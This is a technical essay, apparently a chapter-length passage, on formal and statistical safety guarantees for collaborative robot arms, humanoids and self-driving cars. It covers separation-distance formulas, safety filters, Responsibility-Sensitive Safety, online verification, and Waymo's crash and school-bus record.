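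Sₚ = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

The person approaches at speed vₕ during the system's reaction time Tᵣ and the robot's stopping time Tₛ. The robot continues at speed vᵣ until the system reacts, then travels a distance Sₛ while braking. C is how far a body part can get past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres in that time. The arm moves 0.10 metres before it reacts and 0.15 metres while braking evenly. Adding 0.10 metres for C and Z together gives a protective distance of 0.99 metres. The person's movement accounts for nearly two thirds of it.

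A slower arm can come closer to a person because it stops sooner. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the rule to calculate the highest permitted speed from the current distance. With the same braking force, the arm in the example may move at 0.78 m/s when the person is 80 centimetres away, and it must be stationary once they are within 26 centimetres.

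Many work cells use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where a laser scanner monitors a protective field and a larger warning field around it. The robot slows down steadily as a person crosses the warning field and stops when they enter the protective field.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, object that assuming a constant human speed causes unnecessary stops. Their filter also uses the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the two will get while the robot brakes. This helps when someone is already slowing down. But a person can change direction faster than the robot can stop, so the prediction is a weaker basis for a guarantee than a limit on speed.

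### Contacts and task success in the experiments

Thumm and Althoff tested their filter only in simulation. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to the table and working with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. The moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the filter and in none with it. It reached its target about 65% of the time in both cases.

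In the second experiment, the person blocked the direct path. The unfiltered policy collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter after that, and it never learned to get past the person. The filtered policy learned to go around them. Every collision ended the episode, so the filter also gave the policy more practice. Adding a large penalty for collisions did not help the unfiltered policy.

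The simulation provided exact positions and ordinary human movements, so the absence of collisions mainly shows that the program works as designed. It is not evidence that people and sensors in a factory will meet the assumptions. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) later included the filter in a public benchmark so that others could train policies with it.

Abrupt stops are hard on the machine and unpleasant for people nearby. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found that a trained policy triggered a stop in 2.5% of its steps on a reaching task. They cut this to about 0.25% by checking each action in full before it began and replacing any that might force a stop. Penalizing the policy for stops worked badly in a separate navigation task. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while 0.1 made the policy avoid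 stops but perform worse at the task.

Filters can also disrupt a policy that has learned from human demonstrations by pushing the arm sideways into positions that no demonstration contained. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by slowing the arm along its intended path. The paper's policies take camera images and joint angles as input, but not speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give them unfamiliar inputs.

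The filter ran on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a hand and brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face, with 30 runs for each combination of task and policy. The average success rate was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The arm violated the safety limits in 56% of time steps without the filter and in none with it. A violation means that the arm could have hit the person harder than allowed if the person had moved in the worst possible way, not that it touched anyone. On the sorting task, a control barrier function that steered the arm away from the person reached 43% success, compared with 80% for braking along the path.

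These averages don't show that Römer and colleagues' system did worse than an ordinary controller without a filter on the simulated tasks. The ordinary controller succeeded in 91% of runs, while their system succeeded in 70% with the stops switched off and 69% with them on. Converting the policy's commands into joint movements before filtering them therefore lowered success by 21 percentage points, and the stops lowered it by only one more. The largest drop, from 74% to 34%, was on a task that involves fitting a square nut onto a peg.

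### Allowing contact below an energy limit

An arm that has to stop before every possible contact gets little done beside a busy person. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues therefore developed the SARA shield, which lets the arm keep moving if its kinetic energy at contact would be too low to cause an injury. This approach is known in the standards as power and force limiting.

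To compare it with other rules, they recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the arm stood still. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its planned motion under each rule. The percentages are for a blunt tool and are relative to an arm with no safeguard.

| Rule | Motion completed | Proved safe under the stated assumptions |
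|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment | 59.2% | Yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

When people worked next to the real arm, it completed 93.7% of the motion with the SARA shield and 55.9% with the strategy of stopping at the last moment. Cluttered surroundings may be harder. *X-Safe* (2026) criticises filters that combine reachable sets with simplified robot shapes as too cautious when the arm has to grasp something among other objects.

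The last two rows differ because a hand that can move away tolerates a harder knock than one trapped against a table. The shield treats clamping as possible if a body part could touch both the arm and a fixed object, the gap is small enough to trap it, and the arm is moving towards the object. It makes a similar check for clamping between two links of the arm. It then applies an energy limit that depends on the body part, tool shape and type of contact. For a hand and a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if it is trapped. At one point where Thumm and colleagues tested the arm, its effective mass on impact was 4.26 kg, so these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 and 0.10 m/s.

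The table also marks the second rule, a reduced-speed mode from the standard, as unproved. At 0.25 m/s, the same effective mass carries 0.13 joules, more than six times the limit for trapping a hand with an edge. Thumm and colleagues report that no ISO standard sets force limits for sharp contacts, so they took theirs from injury experiments. Some results look odd, such as letting a wedge hit a free hand with 2.0 joules but a blunt tool with only 0.49, because the wedge limit comes from an injury study and the blunt limit from the standard. Thumm and colleagues also had to assume that human skin responds like the animal dewclaws used in the tests.

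Thumm and colleagues pressed the arm against a force sensor with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. For free contacts, they had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of the swing. That energy also stayed within the limits. The pendulum test is weaker evidence because an impact that isn't fully elastic passes on only part of the arm's energy, and they suspected that some of the impacts weren't fully elastic.

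### How a person can still get hurt

In the first simulated experiment, about 10% of the filtered episodes ended with the person walking into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff count these as safe collisions, in line with the standard. A real person would usually see the arm and avoid it, but someone carrying a box might not. The SARA shield similarly assumes that nobody moves into the arm in a way that makes the impact worse. That assumption matters because even if the arm is at rest, a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 joules, which is more than the limit for a blunt contact and twice the limit for an edge.

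The shield's limits also have to match what the gripper is holding. If the arm picks up a knife and the shield still applies the limits for a blunt tool, a motion can pass the check and still cut someone.

Stopping doesn't end the danger for someone the arm has trapped, because a stationary arm can keep pressing. The SARA shield limits the energy of the initial impact, while a separate reaction handles the lasting pressure. In the tests, that reaction used a force sensor and took up to 100 milliseconds. The shield's check for clamping relies on a complete model of fixed objects nearby and on body sizes that cover 95% of people. Someone has to tell the system if a larger person is working there.

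A filter can't keep the arm away from a person the sensors miss. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system, and for the force tests they entered the position of the body part by hand, so they didn't test detection there. Laser scanners and depth cameras are more practical in a factory, but larger measurement errors require larger capsules around the person, which make the arm stop more often. Standards also limit how often such safety functions may fail, and a risk estimate has to include the failures that remain.

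Finally, people can move faster than the model allows. The 2022 filter assumed at most 2 m/s and the 2024 one at most 1.6 m/s, both with reference to the same standard. Someone lunging for a falling part can exceed either speed. Even with perfect distance measurements, if the person in the earlier example runs at 3 m/s, they reach the arm after about 0.26 seconds, while it is still moving at almost half a metre per second.

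### Machines that fall when they stop

The induction argument needs a final state in which the machine can remain without doing anything. A walking humanoid has no such state mid-step, because it falls if it loses power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's emergency stop has to be another controller, which keeps the robot balanced and brings it into a stable posture. This stop depends on working motors, sensors and software, and on enough grip under the feet, when something may already have gone wrong.

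A filter could treat the fall as part of the stopping motion, but a robot 1.6 metres tall would then have to stay more than 3 metres from everyone, which rules out most work alongside people. The robot can hit anything within about 1.6 metres as it falls, and if the fall takes a second, a person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres.

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* instead trains a network to recognise the states from which the emergency controller can reliably reach a stable posture. The robot should then stay within those states. This resembles the arm's verified stop, but it does not provide the same proof, because the network learns the boundary of those states from data and their definition is probabilistic.

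The argument also fails in simpler cases. In one of Thumm, Pelat and Althoff's navigation tasks, a button could become forbidden while the robot was touching it, which put even a stationary robot in violation. They therefore left the buttons out of the guarantee.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 were written for machines that become harmless when they stop, and that no machinery standard governs how a legged robot has to stop. The paper reports a feasibility study of an external emergency-stop system for a humanoid. Established methods applied directly to detecting a hazard and deciding to stop, but only partly to the stop itself. The robot seemed to keep its power on while stopping, but the study could not classify the stop definitively because the stop depended on the robot's internal controller, which was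 outside the certified part.

A standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is in preparation. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced. According to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. In June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft under review, so its requirements can still change. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into a workplace.

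## Driving by formal distance rules: never being the cause of a crash

A robot arm can protect the people around it by stopping, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit by another driver. The arm's filter also relied on a limit to how fast people move. A car's filter that allowed for everything other drivers can physically do would never let the car drive. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore replaced "never crash" with "never cause a crash". They called their rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

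### Why no car can promise never to crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no crash can follow it, whatever anyone else does. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no absolutely safe action, because cars on either side can steer into it while cars close in front and behind leave it no room to escape. It could avoid that position only by never using a motorway with more than two lanes.

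Human drivers have the same problem, and the law doesn't expect them to prevent every crash. It expects reasonable care, which RSS turns into five rules:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on the right of way when someone fails to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The Mobileye team wanted rules with provable properties because they thought test drives could never provide enough evidence of safety. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They estimated that confirming this rate would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

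### The distance to the car in front

Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane and the front one brakes suddenly. In the worst case that RSS considers, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate. Let v be the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b the rear car's minimum braking rate, and B the front car's maximum braking rate.

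- During the response time, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- It then needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) to stop.
- The front car stops after u²/(2B).

The rear car has to stop behind the front car, so the gap at the start must be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. The formula compares only the two stopping points. That is enough when B is at least as large as b, because once the front car is the slower of the two, the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

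Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds before it brakes. It covers 15.4 metres in that time and reaches 31.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124.0 metres to stop. A front car braking at 8 m/s² stops within 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 metres. If the rear car also brakes at 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 21 metres.

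| Rear car's minimum braking | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Up to 10 m/s² | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 83 m | 94 m | 139 m |
| 6 m/s² | 42 m | 53 m | 98 m |
| 8 m/s² | 21 m | 32 m | 77 m |

These numbers determine how strict the promise is. With cars 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,200 cars an hour at a spacing of 83 metres and 4,100 at 21 metres. The last column is calculated as if every car ahead were already stationary, an assumption Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

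A low value of B makes the guarantee easier to break. Suppose the designers set B to 8 m/s², so the rear car keeps a distance of 21 metres. If the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car hits it while travelling about 11 m/s (40 km/h) faster.

When the gap is shorter than d, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car must start braking at b or more within the response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again. If it is stationary, it must not set off. The short gap is not in itself a violation, since another car may have just pulled in.

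### Why there are no crashes if everyone complies

RSS counts a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, because cars side by side are always too close lengthwise and cars in a queue are always too close sideways. The distance that became too short last determines the response. If a car swerves into the next lane just ahead of another, the sideways distance is the last to become too short, so the swerving car has to stop moving sideways and is responsible for a crash if it doesn't.

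Two cars can collide only when both distances are too short. Just before that first happens, at least one distance is still safe, and the definition of a safe distance allows for the worst permitted behaviour during the response time and the braking that follows. So if both cars respond properly, they don't touch before the situation is safe again or they have stopped approaching each other. The same argument applies to the next dangerous moment, much like the induction for the robot arm's verified stop.

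In traffic, a car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. The limits don't conflict because none of them requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate away from another approaching fast from behind, it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time.

This simple version of the proof covers roads where all lanes run alongside each other. Where routes cross or merge, responding to two neighbours may require the car to keep to two different routes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add separate definitions and right-of-way rules for these places.

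The proof also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. To justify this, the Mobileye team proposed detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems, and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate the sensing. Suppose two systems each miss a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if just one in a thousand of the first system's misses has a cause that also makes the second system fail, such as fog, both fail together about 30 times as often. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore depends mainly on independence, which is much harder to test than either system alone.

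### Blame and outcome

RSS defines responsibility as failing to respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible. To that extent, "never causes a crash" is true by definition. The more important question is whether this definition matches what people would accept as fault.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car with too short a gap behind it must not brake harder than B, the maximum braking assumed when calculating the safe distance. Suppose B is 8 m/s² and the car behind has kept the resulting safe distance of 21 metres. If the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child and is hit from behind, RSS holds that driver responsible for the crash, although a court would probably blame the driver behind.

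Even where the definition of responsibility matches the law, it doesn't measure how many people get hurt. A car that often brakes sharply for harmless objects may be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being responsible. The fifth rule somewhat narrows this gap between avoiding responsibility and preventing injuries. It requires the car to take evasive action when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else. Crash records, such as those of Waymo's fleet, are needed to show how often crashes still happen.

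### Brakes, hills and bends

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes, because it compares only where the two cars stop. If both travel at 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² and the rear car at 8, the formula gives a safe distance of 2.4 metres. But the rear car starts braking later and gains 6.2 metres on the front car before their speeds match. It would therefore hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The paper corrects this with a second calculation for the moment when the speeds are equal.

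Most of their other objections concern numbers that nobody on the road knows exactly. Most vehicles can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but some can, and owners fit better brakes and tyres. The rear car's own brakes may be hot, wet or worn. Slopes and bends also change how hard a car can brake. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² on a flat road manages only about 7 m/s² on a 10% descent. In a bend that takes 5 m/s² of sideways grip, it has about 6.2 m/s² left for braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that RSS leaves out the road's geometry because it describes positions relative to the lane, so the values of b and B have to account for bends.

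Conditions can also change during the manoeuvre. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² on dry asphalt while the car behind is on a wet patch and can brake at only 4 m/s², the safe distance was 83 metres, not 21, and the rear car may not detect this until it is braking. Always assuming the worst road conditions would prevent such crashes, but Koopman and colleagues doubt that people would want a car that always keeps the distance needed on an icy hill.

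One proposal is to divide the operating conditions into many small domains, such as "dry, flat, straight", and prove the rules safe within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right domain. The proofs still hold, but the overall guarantee becomes probabilistic, and its strength depends on how well the car recognises conditions such as a wet patch.

The paper criticizes RSS but is also partly a reply, because Weast worked at Intel, which was testing RSS in its fleet with Mobileye, and the three were working on a joint project to check and improve the rules. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that RSS allows agile driving without blocking traffic. It also extends the rules to cars with human drivers, by braking for a driver who gets too close. It promises that crashes caused by driving decisions would largely disappear, but this still requires every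 road user to comply with the rules.

### A standard for the assumptions

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since published a standard, IEEE 2846-2022, for what designers should assume about other people. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour for a set of driving scenarios, according to the working group's web page, *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. A paper from the working group applies these assumptions to several formal safety models, and IEEE approved an amendment to the standard in 2025.

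The standard doesn't set the fixed numbers the Mobileye team asked for. A developer still has to decide how hard the car ahead might brake in a given situation. IEEE (2024) issued a separate guide, IEEE 3321, on choosing and validating such values. Two manufacturers could presumably follow both documents and still keep different distances. The working group states that compliance with the guide "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

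### Putting the rules around a learned planner

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes the RSS rules more as a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than as instructions for how to drive. Because the rules don't tell a car where to go, they work as a runtime filter around any planner, including a neural network.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, known as a simplex architecture. The planner drives while the gap is at least d. When the gap falls below d, a switch hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The planner takes over again once the gap exceeds d by some margin. As with the racing car's filter, the proof requires no assumptions about the planner.

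### Computing every lawful movement

A fixed formula is quick to check, but it doesn't look for a way around an obstacle. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, developed a filter that plans its own escape manoeuvres. Their goal is "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, his doctoral thesis, describes the method and tests in detail. The filter repeats these steps:

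1. It takes the planner's intended path and the measured positions and speeds of everyone nearby, with their uncertainties.
2. For each road user, it computes all the space they could occupy over the next few seconds by any lawful movement. This is a set-based prediction, a reachable set limited by traffic law as well as physics.
3. It looks for a fail-safe manoeuvre that branches off the intended path as late as possible, avoids all that space and ends where the car can remain safe indefinitely, for example stationary in its lane.
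4. If it finds one, the car follows the intended path up to the branching point. Otherwise it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous round.

A left turn shows what this adds to a distance rule. In a scenario recorded in Munich, the car had to cross the path of oncoming traffic and then a cycle lane with a cyclist in it. Any fail-safe manoeuvre had to end before or after the junction. The car waited while the cyclist might still be in its way, then turned as soon as the filter could verify that no oncoming car driving at a lawful speed could reach the junction in time to collide with it.

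Pek applied the filter to this turn, to a lane change in dense traffic, and to a pedestrian stepping into the road. For the turn and the pedestrian, he compared three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The car stayed safe with all three, though the filter had to brake at up to 6 m/s² at the junction with the planner that ignored traffic. The tests replayed recorded traffic, so other road users could not react to the car.

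In another 127 runs on a test track, a real BMW faced foam dummies, simulated vehicles and simulated pedestrians. A planner built to behave erratically generated some of the car's intended paths, and the filter braked or swerved in time. The speed limit was 15 m/s (54 km/h).

The pedestrian scenario shows the weak point of legal safety. The man was walking along the pavement looking at his phone. Pek's rules did not allow him to step in front of a car, so the prediction would normally have left that movement out. Pek removed the rule for this pedestrian in advance, and suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions. A proof about all lawful movements therefore protects a careless pedestrian only if another program, probably a learned one, first predicts that he will break the law.

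### How often the filter intervened

Pek and Althoff pointed out that earlier methods of this kind were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second, looked only a limited time ahead and often had no fallback. In the thesis, prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning took 16.1, which together would allow about 27 checks a second.

To see whether the filter interferes too much, Pek recorded a person driving a 17-kilometre route around Munich in afternoon traffic and later ran the filter on the data. The drive with the most interventions lasted 21 minutes and included 6,157 checks. The filter found a fail-safe manoeuvre in 98.4% of them. Pek examined the other 101 individually:

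| Cause | Checks | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Measurements too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the program | 33 | No |
| Planning software failed without a clear cause | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | No |

At this rate of checking, 101 failures amount to about 21 seconds of driving. That is a small drawback to accept for a proof, and better software could remove many of the unjustified cases. But each needless braking is still a problem. In the longest one, the car would have slowed from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds because another vehicle had turned into a car park.

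Pek reports no unsafe situations among those the filter accepted, but he judged safety by the same legal rules the filter uses. His result shows that the filter applies those rules consistently, not that they cover everything people do. Pek and colleagues' claim that the method could drastically reduce accidents is plausible, though none of these tests measured an accident rate.

### Rule layers over end-to-end networks

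Many newer driving systems use a single large network that turns camera, radar and laser data into a planned path or a steering command. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most published work on such networks reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and practical systems will probably need runtime checks around the network.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to TransFuser v6, a network trained by imitation, without retraining it. Five rules limit the throttle, brake and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance based on RSS. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest permitted command.

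On simulated benchmarks of rare situations, the guard raised the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, with no loss in the overall driving score. That is a large improvement from a few formulas, but at least 47% of those collisions still happened with the rules switched on.

This may be partly because the guard gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to check. It uses the network's object detections, map of the scene and planned path. Radar adds an independent check for solid objects, but only near that path. When the path bends around an obstacle, the guard narrows the area it monitors and relies on the network to steer past it.

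The braking rule is also looser than a proof would require. For a red light, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop. With 20 metres left and braking at 5 m/s², that is √(2 × 5 × 20), or 14.1 m/s. At this speed the guard only forbids throttle, although the car would have to brake at the full 5 m/s² to stop at the line. The guard increases braking only as the car exceeds this speed, so stopping in time depends on a buffer built into the distance and on brakes stronger than the rule assumes.

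Other designs give the safety layer more independent information or more control. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) checks the proposed motion against laser measurements of occupied space as well as tracked objects, and carries any requirement to stop over from one step to the next. *Argus* (2025) monitors an end-to-end system for hazards and, when it detects one, hands over to a simpler controller based on a car-following model. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) runs a separate safety layer beside TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network, but gives that layer some of the network's outputs, including obstacle detections. Sharing these outputs can prevent unnecessary braking, but the more the safety layer relies on them, the less it can do about an object the network has missed.

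## Waymo's fleet: what mileage shows, and the school buses it kept passing

The Mobileye team turned to proofs because it doubted that test drives could ever provide enough evidence. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven about 271 million miles in its five main cities with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to its own figures.

This record is strong evidence that the cars are involved in fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in the same period, they repeatedly drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, which is illegal even if nobody gets hurt. In November 2026, a US regulator opened an inquiry into why this continued after Waymo had reported fixing the fault.

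### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n trials go well, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

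Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven at the time. A fleet would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, twelve and a half years.

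The distance grows with every death, because the 3 in the formula gives way to a larger number.

| Deaths so far | Number that replaces 3 | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. With k deaths, the relative error of the estimate is about 1.96/√k at 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 20% therefore takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

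Waymo's 271 million miles almost exactly match the distance in the first row, but that row applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Average human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's true rate were half that, one or two deaths would be most likely, which is too few to show whether the fleet was safer than human drivers or just lucky.

### Comparing crashes by severity

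Less severe crashes are much more common, so they allow a clearer comparison with human drivers. Waymo publishes the reduction both as a percentage and as a number of crashes. The figures for serious injuries and airbags come from its comparison table, and those for injuries of any kind come from its summary of the same miles. The crash counts below are calculated from these figures by division. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rate were known exactly, so the real uncertainty is larger.

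| Outcome | Reduction | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | about 3 | about 58 | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | about 78 | about 435 | 78% to 86% |
| Any injury | 82% | about 185 | about 1,026 | 79% to 84% |

A comparison like this depends on which human drivers are chosen. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and it counts every crash regardless of fault. Counting every crash is a good choice because it includes those for which the RSS rules would clear the car of responsibility. The benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars drive as well as a careful person. For slight injuries, the benchmark also depends on an estimate of how many crashes people never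 report. This matters much less for serious injuries, which are hard to hide.

In an older paper accepted by the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human driving across 11 types of crash. Waymo's crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent.

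These are the company's own analyses, although other parties can check some of the data. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities, and the research has passed peer review and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, has also studied Waymo independently. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over four cities, but a higher rate than human drivers in one of them, Austin. Waymo had probably driven few miles in Austin by 2024, so a handful of crashes could have raised the rate. Even so, an average over several cities may not apply to the next one.

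The miles support the claim that Waymo's cars, on the streets they served, had far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. Even if human drivers had only half as many airbag crashes as Waymo calculated, the reduction would still be about 64%. The claim about serious injuries is also well supported, though it rests on about three crashes, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage. The miles do not yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, and they provide little evidence about snow, country roads or cities Waymo has not mapped. Quartz cites analysts who make the same two points, that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

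### Old miles and new software

A robotaxi company regularly updates its driving software, so a statistical bound strictly applies only to the version that drove the miles. Discarding the old miles after each update would be too pessimistic, since most of the program stays the same, but counting them in full assumes that the update made nothing worse.

One compromise is to give each old mile a weight w between 0 and 1. With no failures in n old miles and m new ones, the bound becomes 3/(m + w·n). For a fleet with 100 million failure-free miles on the old version and 10 million on the new one, the bound is 2.7 failures per 100 million miles if w = 1, 5 if w = 0.5, and 30 if w = 0. While there are no failures, the data cannot determine w, so the choice has to rest on an argument about what changed and which behaviour the change could affect.

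Such an argument can easily be wrong. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first inquiry into the school buses with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. Waymo later traced the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Those 100 million miles should therefore have counted for almost nothing in judging whether the cars would stay behind a school bus, though nobody knew this when the release went out.

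Phil Koopman, who co-wrote the criticism of the RSS formula, drew a similar conclusion in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He points out that most of the miles Waymo was citing came from other versions of the software, and calls the school-bus violations tangible proof that an argument from total mileage is an illusion. That goes too far for injuries, because Waymo's reported reduction in serious injuries has held up through many releases, at 94% after 220 million miles and 95% after 271 million. But his criticism does apply to behaviour that comes up rarely and that one software change can break.

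### Making rare crashes common in a simulator

If every update needs new evidence, a developer needs a faster way to collect it. Simulation removes the danger, but it is still slow because a realistic simulator produces crashes as rarely as real traffic does. Researchers therefore use importance sampling, which makes dangerous situations more common in simulation than in real traffic and then corrects the results for the difference.

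Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters, and the self-driving car crashes in one of 1,000 such cut-ins and never otherwise. The crash rate is then one in 10 million. A simulator that produces cut-ins at their real frequency would need a billion encounters to produce 100 crashes. If it instead makes half of all encounters dangerous cut-ins, it produces 100 crashes in 200,000 encounters. To correct for the extra cut-ins, we multiply the simulated crash rate by the ratio of the real cut-in frequency to the simulated one, 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is (100/200,000) × 0.0002, the same one in 10 million, from 5,000 times fewer encounters.

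In general, with P for the probability of an encounter in real traffic and Q for its probability in the simulator,

crash rate = average over simulated encounters of (1 if it ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × P/Q

Choosing Q is difficult because many cars in heavy traffic make decisions many times a second, and a crash may require a particular combination of them. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to find such combinations. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is harmless and offers nothing to learn from. Their method removes the harmless moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. The trained cars behave normally most of the time and make a hostile move only when it is likely to matter. Feng and colleagues tested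 a real automated car on closed tracks, using the trained cars as virtual traffic around it. They report that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

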